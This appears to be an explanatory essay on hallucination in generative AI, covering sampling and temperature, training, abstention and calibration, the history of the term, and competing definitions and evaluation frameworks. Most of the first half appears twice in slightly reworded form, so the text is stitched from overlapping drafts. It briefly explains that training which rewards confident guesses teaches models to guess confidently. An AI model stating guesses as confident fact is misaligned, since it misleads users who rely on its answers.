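# Hallucination in Generative Models: How to Define It and How to Judge When Outputs Are Reliable

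## What generative models do and how "hallucination" came to name their errors

In artificial intelligence, "hallucination" is the usual name for an output from a generative model that looks right but is false or unsupported, such as a citation to a paper that does not exist, a summary with a date that is not in the original article, or a picture of a person with three hands. Generative models now write text, draw images, propose molecules and forecast the weather. Researchers disagree about which mistakes to call hallucinations, and some use the term for outputs that are not mistakes at all.

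### Learning a distribution, then sampling from it

A generative model learns a probability distribution from data and produces new examples by sampling from it. For photographs of faces, the distribution would give most of its probability to arrangements of pixels that look like a face and almost none to television static. Engineers train the model, usually a neural network, which is a large formula with adjustable numbers, by changing those numbers until the formula assigns high probability to the examples in the data. Sampling means drawing a new item at random, with more probable items drawn more often.

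A language model does this for text, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the draw lands on a marker that ends the text. The probability of the whole text is the product of the steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

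In *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, Oliver Bown, who studies computational creativity, asks what follows "the tail that wags the …". "Dog" is very likely, but other answers are possible. Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1. Developers can adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, "dog" rises to about 0.99, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.75. Higher temperatures therefore make the model choose less probable tokens more often, which Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, describes as a trade-off between variety and accuracy. A model can still make errors at a low temperature, because the most likely continuation of a sentence can be false.

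Bown also gives an example of an error. Asked to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that begins "Development and the …", GPT-4 produced "Development and the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?" The words after the colon are not in Downing's title but are the title of someone else's paper, on alternative models of biological evolution. GPT-4 could still produce them because the sampling procedure selects words by plausibility, and they plausibly continue a title about evolution.

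Most image generators are diffusion models, which work by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to a real photograph in many steps until only static is left. The network learns to estimate which part of the picture is noise at any stage. To make a new image, the program starts from pure static, has the network estimate the noise, subtracts some of it, and repeats. The broad layout emerges early and the fine texture late. If the user has typed a description, the network also uses it to make each estimate. The starting static holds no facts about the world, so every detail in the finished image comes from the description or from what the network learned. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, once rendered the Glenfinnan Viaduct in Scotland with two railway tracks, as many viaducts have, although the real one has a single track.

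NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US standards agency's guidance on generative AI, treats false outputs as a natural result of this design, because a system that approximates the statistics of its training data will produce some accurate statements and some inaccurate ones.

### Training, abstention and calibration

Engineers train a language model in at least two stages. In the first, called pretraining, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training program assigns a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 for a token given a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for one given 0.01. Adjusting the network to lower the average penalty teaches it a great deal about the world, because facts help to predict text. But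 the penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so the network also learns to give a high probability to misconceptions that people repeat often enough.

Later training turns this predictor of text into something that answers questions. Developers fit the network to example answers written by people, then have people or programs score its outputs and adjust it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If confident guesses score higher than admissions of ignorance, the network will learn to guess confidently.

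Later training can also teach a model to abstain, or decline to answer, for example by saying that it does not know. "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other, and training can make it likely in the right places. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'* (2025) that language models always provide an answer and have no inherent mechanism for "I don't know". This is roughly true of a model fresh from pretraining but out of date for finished products. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that in their model Claude, the circuits behind declining are active by default, and enough information about the subject switches them off. Some false answers arose when a familiar name switched them off even though the model had little other information about the person.

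Knowing when to decline to answer requires a usable measure of confidence. A model is well calibrated if its stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. Someone who predicts a 50% chance of heads before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but can't tell you how any toss will land. A calibrated model can also make false statements. If it puts 60% on the right answer and a program samples from that distribution, about four in ten answers will be wrong, and they may be worded as firmly as the right ones.

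### From clean fingerprints to false citations

The word "hallucination" entered computing as the name of something useful. Eric Mjolsness, a student of the physicist John Hopfield, wanted a neural network that could clean up smudged fingerprint images. *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* (Mjolsness, 1986) describes a plan to build a network that turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like stripes, then refine it so that a real, noisy print would yield the nearest clean one. Mjolsness called the first stage "hallucination". It checked whether the network had the right "vocabulary" of outputs before it was used to clean up a particular print.

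Surveys often credit the first use of the term to a later work, *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000), which began as a 1999 technical report. It dealt with surveillance pictures in which a face may be only 12 by 16 pixels. Baker and Kanade's program enlarged such faces up to eightfold in each direction. For each spot in the new picture, it searched a collection of sharp face photographs for the best match to the blurred input there and copied the match's fine detail. It then solved for an image that agreed with the copied detail and would also shrink back to the blurred original. Baker and Kanade wrote that the extra pixels are "in effect, hallucinated".

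They tested the method on photographs of 100 people, comparing it with a standard interpolation formula that assumes nothing about faces. Once the program had about 5,000 training samples, it almost never did worse than the formula on a face. It did worse on a set of miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes. The borrowed detail helped when the training examples resembled the subject but did harm otherwise. Two of their remarks read differently today. They noted that features such as eyebrows and lips appeared in the output although the input held little evidence of them. They also expected that a person shown the enlarged face would be "much more confident" about having seen it before, though they granted that enlargement had added no new information.

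Over the following two decades, the favourable sense gave way to an unfavourable one. Even in computer vision, researchers began to speak of hallucination when a captioning program named objects that were not in the picture. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used the word for a small text-generating network that had made up a web link. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material". These gross errors were easy to provoke, and anyone who could read both languages would notice them.

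In research on summarisation, "hallucination" came to cover any passage of a summary that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces this usage to work by Maynez and colleagues in 2020. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) made a version of it the standard definition, describing hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Following Maynez and colleagues, the survey separates faithfulness, meaning agreement with the source or input that the model received, from factuality, meaning agreement with the real world. It also divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misstate the source, and extrinsic ones, which go beyond it.

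If outputs are judged by their faithfulness to the input, a correct output can count as a hallucination. Ji and colleagues point out that a model can reproduce a real person's email address or phone number from its training data, and they class this as a form of hallucination because the information does not appear in the input. The number may be correct, which is why reproducing it does harm. They also note that researchers on summarisation accept very little unsupported content, while those who build conversational systems accept more, because a system that only repeats what the user said is dull to talk to.

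Chatbot users often type only a question, with no source document to which the answer could be faithful or unfaithful, so people started checking answers against facts about the world. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations, which it explained as "confident statements that are not true". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, newspapers began using the word, and in 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary added the new sense. The meaning has since broadened again. Liu and colleagues describe tests of AI agents, systems that act over many steps, in which a hallucination is an action that does not fit the instructions or the state of the environment.

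The older senses of "hallucination" stayed in use after newer ones appeared. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher might not, because it is true. Anyone comparing the hallucination rates in two papers therefore first has to find out which standard each paper used.

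Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched medical and general research databases in the autumn of 2023 for definitions of hallucination that applied to language models, and also found no consistent usage. Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues, in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people judged outputs by hand, and found that definitions, terms and procedures varied substantially. This is a problem because researchers use human judgements to test their automatic detectors.

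### Whether to keep the word

Many people dislike the term for a reason that has little to do with consistency. A person who hallucinates has an experience of something that is not there. Marwala's complaint is that "an AI is not perceiving reality in the first place", so it cannot misperceive it either. Marwala thinks that the metaphor makes a predictable engineering fault look like a mysterious glitch in an emerging mind, and that it shifts blame from the developer to the machine. The essay offers no evidence that readers do draw these conclusions. Bown has a different worry: if some outputs are hallucinations, the rest must come from the model's having looked at the facts, and a bare language model arrives at its true sentences and its false ones by the same process. (Some writers conclude that every output is a hallucination, or that "bullshit" would be the better word.)

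The analogy can be defended. Ji and colleagues start from a psychiatric definition of hallucination, a percept "in the absence of an appropriate stimulus", and mainly carry over how convincing it is. Hallucinated text seems to the reader to rest on something real, much as a hallucination feels real to the person who has it. On this account, the likeness concerns the reader's position, so it holds whether or not the model has anything comparable to perception.

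The best-known replacement is "confabulation", a clinical word for the false memories that some patients report with no intention to deceive. It improves on "hallucination" by dropping the reference to the senses. NIST adopts it, defining confabulation as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users, and notes that some commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" as attributing human characteristics to machines. "Confabulation" is open to the same objection, since it also describes something patients do. It also leaves the definition unsettled, because a few pages later NIST extends the term to outputs that diverge from the prompt or other input, or that contradict what the system stated earlier. If a summary includes a true statement that is not in the source document, that statement may count as confabulation under the extension,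 but not under the first definition, which requires the content to be erroneous or false.

"Hallucination" is already in general use, which counts against every substitute. NIST has to mention it so that readers will know what "confabulation" means. Maleki and colleagues call it a misnomer but use it in their title, and Liu and colleagues keep the word while trying to repair its definition. A newer proposal by the linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie, "undesirable output", avoids the metaphor but puts a false date in the same category as an insult. Wide use seems to me a good enough reason to keep "hallucination" in practice, though it doesn't address Marwala's objection.

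## What generative models do and how "hallucination" came to name their errors

In artificial intelligence, "hallucination" is the usual name for an output that looks right but is false or unsupported, such as a citation to a paper that nobody wrote, a summary with a date that the original article never gives, or a picture of a person with three hands. These outputs come from generative models, which now write text, draw images, propose molecules and forecast the weather. Researchers disagree about which of the models' mistakes to call hallucinations, and some also use the term for outputs that are not mistakes.

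### Learning a distribution, then sampling from it

A generative model learns a probability distribution from data and produces new examples by sampling from it, which means drawing items at random so that more probable items turn up more often. For photographs of faces, the distribution would give most of its probability to arrangements of pixels that look like a face and almost none to television static. To learn the distribution, engineers feed examples to a neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, and adjust the numbers until the network gives the examples high probability.

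A language model does this for text, one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program draws one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the draw lands on a marker that ends the text. The probability of the whole text is the product of the steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

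In *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, Oliver Bown, who studies computational creativity, asks what follows "the tail that wags the …". "Dog" is very likely, but other answers are possible. Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and "cat" 0.1. Developers can adjust these probabilities with a setting called temperature, T, which raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, "dog" rises to about 0.99, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.75. High temperatures therefore let through more of the less probable tokens, which Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, describes as a balance between creativity and factual accuracy. A model can still make errors at a low temperature, because the most likely continuation of a sentence can be false.

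When Bown asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing beginning "Development and the …", it produced "Development and the Baldwin Effect: Evolution by Any Other Name?" The words after the colon are not in Downing's title but are the title of someone else's paper, on alternative models of biological evolution. The sampling procedure selects words by how plausible they are, and these are a plausible continuation of a title about evolution.

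Many image generators are diffusion models, which work by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to a real photograph over many steps until only static is left, and the network learns to estimate which part of the picture is noise at any step. To make a new image, the program starts from pure static, has the network estimate the noise, subtracts some of it, and repeats. The broad layout emerges before the fine texture. If the user has typed a description, it guides each estimate. Since the initial static holds no facts about the world, every detail in the finished image has to come from the description, from what the network learned, or from chance. Sora, OpenAI's video generator, once rendered the Glenfinnan Viaduct in Scotland with two railway tracks, as many other viaducts have, although the real one has a single track.

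NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the US standards agency's guidance on generative AI, describes false outputs as a natural result of this design, because a system that approximates the statistics of its training data will sometimes produce accurate statements and sometimes inaccurate ones.

### Training, abstention and calibration

Engineers train a language model in at least two stages, the first of which is pretraining on an enormous body of text. At each position in the text, the training program takes the probability p that the network gave to the actual next token and computes a penalty of −log p. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Adjusting the network to lower the average penalty teaches it a great deal about the world, because facts help to predict text. But the penalty depends only on how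 well the network predicts the text, so a misconception that people repeat often enough also gets a high probability.

Later training turns this text predictor into a system that answers questions. Developers fit the network to example answers that people have written, then have people or programs score its outputs and adjust it so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If confident guesses score higher than admissions of ignorance, the network will learn to guess confidently.

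Later training can also teach abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". That phrase is a string of tokens like any other, and training can make it likely in the right places. Tshilidzi Marwala, writing in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'* (2025), holds that language models always provide an answer and have no inherent mechanism for "I don't know", which is roughly fair to a model fresh from pretraining but wrong about finished products. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that their model Claude has such a mechanism, in which the circuits behind declining are active by default and enough information about the subject switches them off. Some false answers arose when a familiar name switched these circuits off even though the model had little other information about the person.

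Knowing when to decline to answer requires a usable measure of confidence. Calibration is the match between a model's stated or implied confidence and the share of its answers that are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. Someone who predicts a 50% chance of heads before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in guessing the result. Calibration also doesn't prevent false statements. If a model assigns 60% probability to the right answer and a program samples from that distribution, about four in ten answers will be wrong, and they may sound as confident as the right ones.

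### From clean fingerprints to false citations

"Hallucination" entered computing as the name of something useful. Eric Mjolsness, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, wanted a neural network that could clean up noisy fingerprint images. *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* (Mjolsness, 1986) describes a plan to build a network that turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like stripes, then refine it so that a real, noisy print would yield a clean one close to it. Mjolsness called the first stage "hallucination". Its purpose was to give the network the right "vocabulary" of outputs before it had to match a particular print.

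Later writers often credit the first use to another paper, *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000), which began as a 1999 technical report. It dealt with surveillance pictures in which a face may be only 12 by 16 pixels, and described a program that enlarged such faces up to eightfold in each direction. For each spot in the new picture, the program searched a collection of sharp face photographs for the one that best matched the blurred input at that spot, and borrowed its fine detail. It then solved for an image that agreed with the borrowed detail and would also shrink back to the blurred original. Baker and Kanade wrote that the extra pixels are "in effect, hallucinated".

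Baker and Kanade tested the method on photographs of 100 people, comparing it with a standard interpolation formula that assumes nothing about faces. Once the program had about 5,000 training samples, it almost never did worse than the formula on a face. It did do worse on a set of miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes. The detail borrowed from the training examples helped when those examples resembled the subject and otherwise made the result worse. The paper noted that features such as eyebrows and lips appeared in the output although the input held little evidence of them. Baker and Kanade granted that enlargement had added no new information, but they expected that a person shown the enlarged face would be "much more confident" in saying whether they had seen it before.

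Over the following two decades, "hallucination" also took on an unfavourable sense, even within computer vision, where researchers began to use it for captioning programs naming objects that were not in the picture. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used the word when a small text-generating network made up a web link. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues applied it to machine translation in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), for translations "completely untethered from the source material". These gross failures were easy to find with a simple search and obvious to anyone who could read both languages.

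In summarisation, even a true statement can count as a hallucination. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace this usage to Maynez and colleagues (2020), who counted any passage of a summary that the source document does not support. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, took the standard definition to be generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Following Maynez and colleagues, they distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the source or input the model received, from factuality, which is agreement with the real world. They also divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misstate the source, and extrinsic ones, which go beyond it.

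Under a standard of faithfulness to the input, even correct information can count as hallucination. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model that reproduces somebody's real email address or phone number from its training data. They class this as hallucination because the information does not appear in the input. The contact details may be correct, which is why revealing them does harm. They also note that researchers on summarisation accept very little unsupported content, while those who build conversational systems accept more because they also want the conversation to be engaging.

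Chatbot users often type a question without supplying a source document. The answer then has no text to be unfaithful to, so people started checking answers against facts about the world. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, it warned of hallucinations, which it described as "confident statements that are not true". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, newspapers began using the word, and in 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary added the new sense. The meaning has since broadened again. Liu and colleagues describe tests of AI agents, systems that act over many steps, in which a hallucination is an action that does not fit the instructions or the state of the environment.

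Researchers still use the older senses of "hallucination" alongside the newer ones. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher might not, since the answer is true. Anyone comparing hallucination rates from two papers therefore first has to find out which standard each paper used.

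Literature reviews have also found that researchers use "hallucination" inconsistently. In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) searched medical and general research databases in the autumn of 2023 for definitions that applied to language models, and found no consistent usage. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues reviewed 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people judged outputs by hand, and found that definitions, terms and procedures varied substantially. This variation is a problem because researchers treat human judgement as the gold standard for this kind of evaluation.

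### Whether to keep the word

Many people dislike the term for a reason that has little to do with consistency. A person who hallucinates has an experience of something that is not there. Marwala complains that an AI "is not perceiving reality in the first place", so it cannot misperceive it either. Marwala thinks that the metaphor makes a predictable engineering fault look like a mysterious glitch in an emerging mind, and that it shifts blame from the developer to the machine. The essay offers no evidence that readers do draw these conclusions. Bown has a different worry: if some outputs are hallucinations, the rest must come from the model's having looked at the facts, and a bare language model arrives at its true sentences and its false ones by the same process. (Some writers conclude that every output is a hallucination, or that "bullshit" would be the better word.)

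The analogy with human hallucination can be defended. Ji and colleagues start from a psychological definition, a percept "in the absence of an appropriate stimulus", and carry over mainly how convincing the result is. Hallucinated text seems to the reader to rest on something real, much as a hallucination feels real to the person who has it. On this account, the analogy compares the reader with the person hallucinating, so it does not require the model to perceive anything. Whether some models have anything comparable to perception is a separate question.

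The best-known replacement is "confabulation", a clinical word for the false memories that some patients report with no intention to deceive. It improves on "hallucination" by dropping the reference to the senses. NIST adopts it, defining confabulation as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users, and notes that some commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" as attributing human characteristics to machines. But confabulation is also a human behavior, so the new word is open to the same objection. The definition also remains unsettled, because later in the same document NIST extends the term to outputs that diverge from the prompt or other input, or that contradict what the system stated earlier. If a summary includes a true statement that the source document does not contain, the statement is not a confabulation under the first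 definition but may well be one under the extension.

The argument against all the substitutes is that "hallucination" is already in general use. NIST has to mention it so that readers will know what "confabulation" means. Maleki and colleagues call it a misnomer yet use it in their title, and Liu and colleagues try to repair the definition while keeping the word. A newer proposal by the linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie, "undesirable output", avoids the metaphor but puts a false date in the same category as an insult. The argument from general use is hard to resist in practice, but it doesn't answer Marwala's objection.

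### What a judge has to decide

Anyone deciding whether to rely on an output has to answer several questions, whatever the errors are called. Bown's half-invented title is a convenient test case.

- What should the judge check it against? Whatever plays this part is the reference. GPT-4 had no document to work from, so the natural reference is the bibliographic record. Had Bown pasted in a reading list with a misprint in it, the list and the record would disagree, and the judge would have to choose between them.
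- Does truth settle the matter? "Baldwin Effect" is correct. The network may have learned that title, or the phrase may simply be a likely one in a title about development and evolution. On some definitions the difference matters.
- How often does this happen? One bad title reveals almost nothing about the rate. Measuring it takes many titles, and a rule for scoring answers that are half right and questions that the model declines.
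- How sure was the model? It may have put a high probability on the first half of the title and a low one on the second. The finished sentence looks the same either way.
- What may anyone do with the output? A reader can look up a title in a library catalogue in a minute, so a fallible title-finder may still save time. NIST's own example is a confabulated summary of patient records that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. There the check takes longer, and skipping it could injure someone.

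## Choosing what an output is checked against

In the Sherlock Holmes example from Liu and colleagues, the model replies that Holmes has no real address, which is false if checked against the passage about Baker Street but true if checked against the real world. Researchers on summarisation and question answering can agree on what the passage contains and whether Holmes existed, but they disagree about which source should take precedence when two conflict. The user's question does not settle this, since a pupil taking a reading test should answer "221B Baker Street", while a tourist hoping to meet the detective needs to hear that he is fictional.

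### Faithfulness and factuality

An output can be faithful to its source but not factual, or the reverse. A faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake, while the reply about Holmes is factual but unfaithful to its passage.

Ji and colleagues use summaries of a news article to illustrate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. The article states that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, so a summary that gives 2021 is an intrinsic hallucination. The article also mentions that clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccines have begun, without naming a country. A summary stating that China has started trials is an extrinsic hallucination, and someone who has only the article cannot tell whether it is true.

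The "source" changes with the task. For a summariser it is the article, for a program that puts data into words it is a table or database record, and for a chatbot it is the conversation so far plus any background text. Ji and colleagues found that researchers working on question answering mostly treated world knowledge as the source, which makes faithfulness and factuality the same thing. The use of these terms has also changed. Ji and colleagues use "faithfulness" as the opposite of hallucination, whereas *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, counts failures of either faithfulness or factuality as hallucinations.

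The term "intrinsic hallucination" has had two meanings. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a hallucination that misuses material from the document, whether or not it contradicts the document. One example in the paper is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just chosen to run for mayor of London. One system called him a "former London mayoral candidate". The paper classes this phrase as intrinsic because the idea of a mayoral candidate comes from the article. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, the same phrase is extrinsic because nothing in the article rules out an earlier candidacy.

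Maynez and colleagues also measured how often the choice between the two standards matters. Three annotators judged each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries, some written by machines and some by BBC journalists. More than 70% of the machine summaries contained hallucinations, most of them extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were also factually false. In that sample, checking added material against the document usually gave the same result as checking it against the world. Those systems are old, though, and the ones pretrained on more text added true facts more often. Current models are pretrained on far more text, so the two standards probably give different results more often now.

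### What follows from what

In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), Kees van Deemter argues that the usual categories fail even on the very simple task of putting a few items of data into a sentence. Suppose the data describe a place x as a restaurant with Italian food and low prices. Under an earlier scheme by Ondřej Dušek and Zdeněk Kasner, an output contains a hallucination if it does not follow from the input, and an omission if the input does not follow from it. "x is a veggie restaurant" and "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" each contain both errors, even though the first may well be true and the second contradicts the data.

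Ji and colleagues' categories do separate those two sentences. But they class both "x is a veggie restaurant" and "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" as extrinsic, although only the first leaves out the cuisine and the price. They also have no category for omission, so "x is an Italian restaurant" isn't marked as an error even though it leaves out the price.

Van Deemter's synthesis distinguishes outputs by whether they follow from the input, whether the input follows from them, and, if neither is the case, whether the two contradict each other. In the table, A ⊨ B means that B is true whenever A is, A ⊭ B means that B can be false when A is true, and ¬ means "not". If nothing appears to the left of ⊨, the formula on the right is true whatever the data are.

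| Relation of text to data | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Well matched | input ⊨ output, output ⊨ input | "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" |
| 1a. Too weak | input ⊨ output, output ⊭ input | "x is an Italian restaurant" |
| 1b. Too weak, and true of anything | as 1a, and ⊨ output | "x is Italian or not" |
| 2a. Too strong | input ⊭ output, output ⊨ input | "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" |
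| 2b. Too strong, and self-contradictory | as 2a, and ⊨ ¬output | "x is a veggie steak restaurant" |
| 3a. Independent | neither follows, and input ⊭ ¬output | "x is a veggie restaurant" |
| 3b. Contradictory | neither follows, and input ⊨ ¬output | "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" |

The steak restaurant is "too strong" because in classical logic a contradiction implies everything, including that the place is cheap and Italian. The scheme also works for numbers. If the temperature in the data is above 22 degrees, "above 21" is too weak, "above 23" too strong, "below 25" independent and "below 22" contradictory. In Ji and colleagues' terms, intrinsic hallucination is 3b, and extrinsic hallucination covers 2a and 3a.

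Applying the scheme requires reliable judgements about whether one statement follows from another, which are hard to make in ordinary language. Van Deemter asks whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 degrees. A weather report that promises "wall-to-wall sunshine" would fail a literal check, because there is nothing about walls in the data. People also disagree in their judgements. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition in detecting hallucinations, five annotators judged whether each output followed from a reference text. One judgement depended on whether a "cigarette" has to contain tobacco, and the organisers concluded that different speakers could reasonably give different answers.

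Van Deemter grants that the scheme applies in full only when the task is to express everything in the input. A summary is supposed to leave things out, so it only has to follow from the article. An open question to a chatbot supplies no data for the answer to express. Counting the training data as the input would require a non-classical logic, as Van Deemter notes, because training data contradict themselves. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so every possible answer would count as faithful. For open questions, the judge has to check whether the answer is true of the world.

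### A reference world, a view and a policy

Liu and colleagues try to cover all these tasks with one definition by making the reference a variable. Their framework has five parts:

- W, the reference world model, is whatever counts as the truth for the task. Formally it is a triple (S, H, R), where S is the set of possible states of the world, H is the set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and R is the set of rules for which states and histories can occur together. A document, a database, a web page or a simulator can play this part.
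- V, the view function, picks out the portion of W that the model can observe when it receives input x.
- P, the conflict policy, settles which source wins when sources disagree.
- C(y) is the set of atomic claims in the output y, meaning the smallest statements that someone could check separately.
- T, the truth function, assigns each claim c one of the values true, false and unknown, given W, P and x.

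The definition is then:

y hallucinates with respect to (W, P) if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y)

One false claim is enough to make an output a hallucination. The condition does not include V, so a model can hallucinate even when it has no access to W. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that has no documents to consult and names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The model hallucinates because the winner was Jon Fosse. V helps diagnose whether the model lacked the information or misused it.

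Another invented case shows how the third truth value, unknown, applies. A user asks for the capital of Freedonia, and a search returns a document stating that Freedonia is a fictional country from a 1933 Marx Brothers film and has no capital. The policy is that the document overrides everything else. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt and that two million people live in Freedonia. The claim about the capital is false. The population claim is unknown because no document gives a population, and it would not make the reply a hallucination on its own.

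Their main example for summaries is an article about a company called TechCorp. It reports third-quarter revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, and the chief executive, Jane Smith, blames supply-chain disruptions. The model's summary has TechCorp exceeding expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion and Smith praising its strong performance. Here W is the set of facts in the article, with a rule that the article is complete and authoritative. V is the whole article, and P bars outside knowledge from overriding it. Liu and colleagues extract three claims:

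- TechCorp reported revenue of $2.1 billion: true.
- TechCorp exceeded expectations: false.
- Smith praised the company's strong performance: false.

The summary therefore contains a hallucination, and the second claim alone would have been enough to establish that. The third verdict is less secure. Liu and colleagues' reason is that Smith was explaining a shortfall, but an executive can explain a shortfall and praise the company at the same time. On van Deemter's scheme, the claim looks independent of the article. If the judge adopts the rule that the article is complete, the claim is false, because a complete article would have reported the praise. Without that rule, the claim is unknown and no longer counts as a hallucination. Under the older standard for summaries, any unsupported addition is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. The framework reproduces that standard only if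 the judge adopts a rule of this kind.

In the other main example, a user tells a web-browsing agent to find and click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form has two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent says it will click Submit and issues a command to click a button with the identifier "submit-btn". W is the page's code, together with the instruction and the history of the session. V gives the agent that code, and P ranks the code above the instruction, because an instruction to click a button doesn't mean the button exists. The command implies that a button with the identifier "submit-btn" exists, which is false. Liu and colleagues also mark as false the claim that a Submit button is available. No button has that label, but in HTML, the language of web pages, an ordinary button inside a form submits it by default, so whether the claim is true depends on whether "Submit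 button" refers to the button's label or its function.

Many agents see only a picture of the screen, and for these Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, choose the opposite reference. They judge an action by what the agent could have known. Let s be everything the agent has observed, a the action it took, and a* the best action available to someone who had observed only s. The action is a hallucination if the agent gave a higher probability to a than to a*, and if

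Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) > δ

where Q is the expected payoff of an action, assuming the best possible play from s onwards, and δ is a tolerance for small mistakes. Nobody can compute the best possible play, so human experts who see the same screen stand in for it. Suppose the page displays a picture of a Submit button that is not connected to anything. An agent that reports a working button there hallucinates if W is the page's code. For Jin and colleagues it does not, because a careful person would have clicked too. A company deciding whether to let the agent make payments needs the first verdict, since the payment fails either way. An engineer deciding whether the agent needs more training needs the second.

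### Splitting an output into claims

Liu and colleagues let whoever designs the test decide how to construct C(y), and other researchers have worked out the details. The main reason to split a response, given in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), is that correct text hides an isolated error when a checker judges the whole response at once. The TechCorp summary, for example, closely resembles the article because it has the right company, executive and revenue.

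*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) sets three requirements for splitting a text into claims. If the text is true, every extracted claim must be true. Together, the claims should cover everything verifiable in the text. Each claim should also make sense alone while keeping the meaning it had in context, so "She praised it" has to become "Jane Smith praised TechCorp's performance". A very short answer such as "Jon Fosse" is not a claim, but the instructions in *TriQua* (2026) allow the splitter to combine it with the question to make one.

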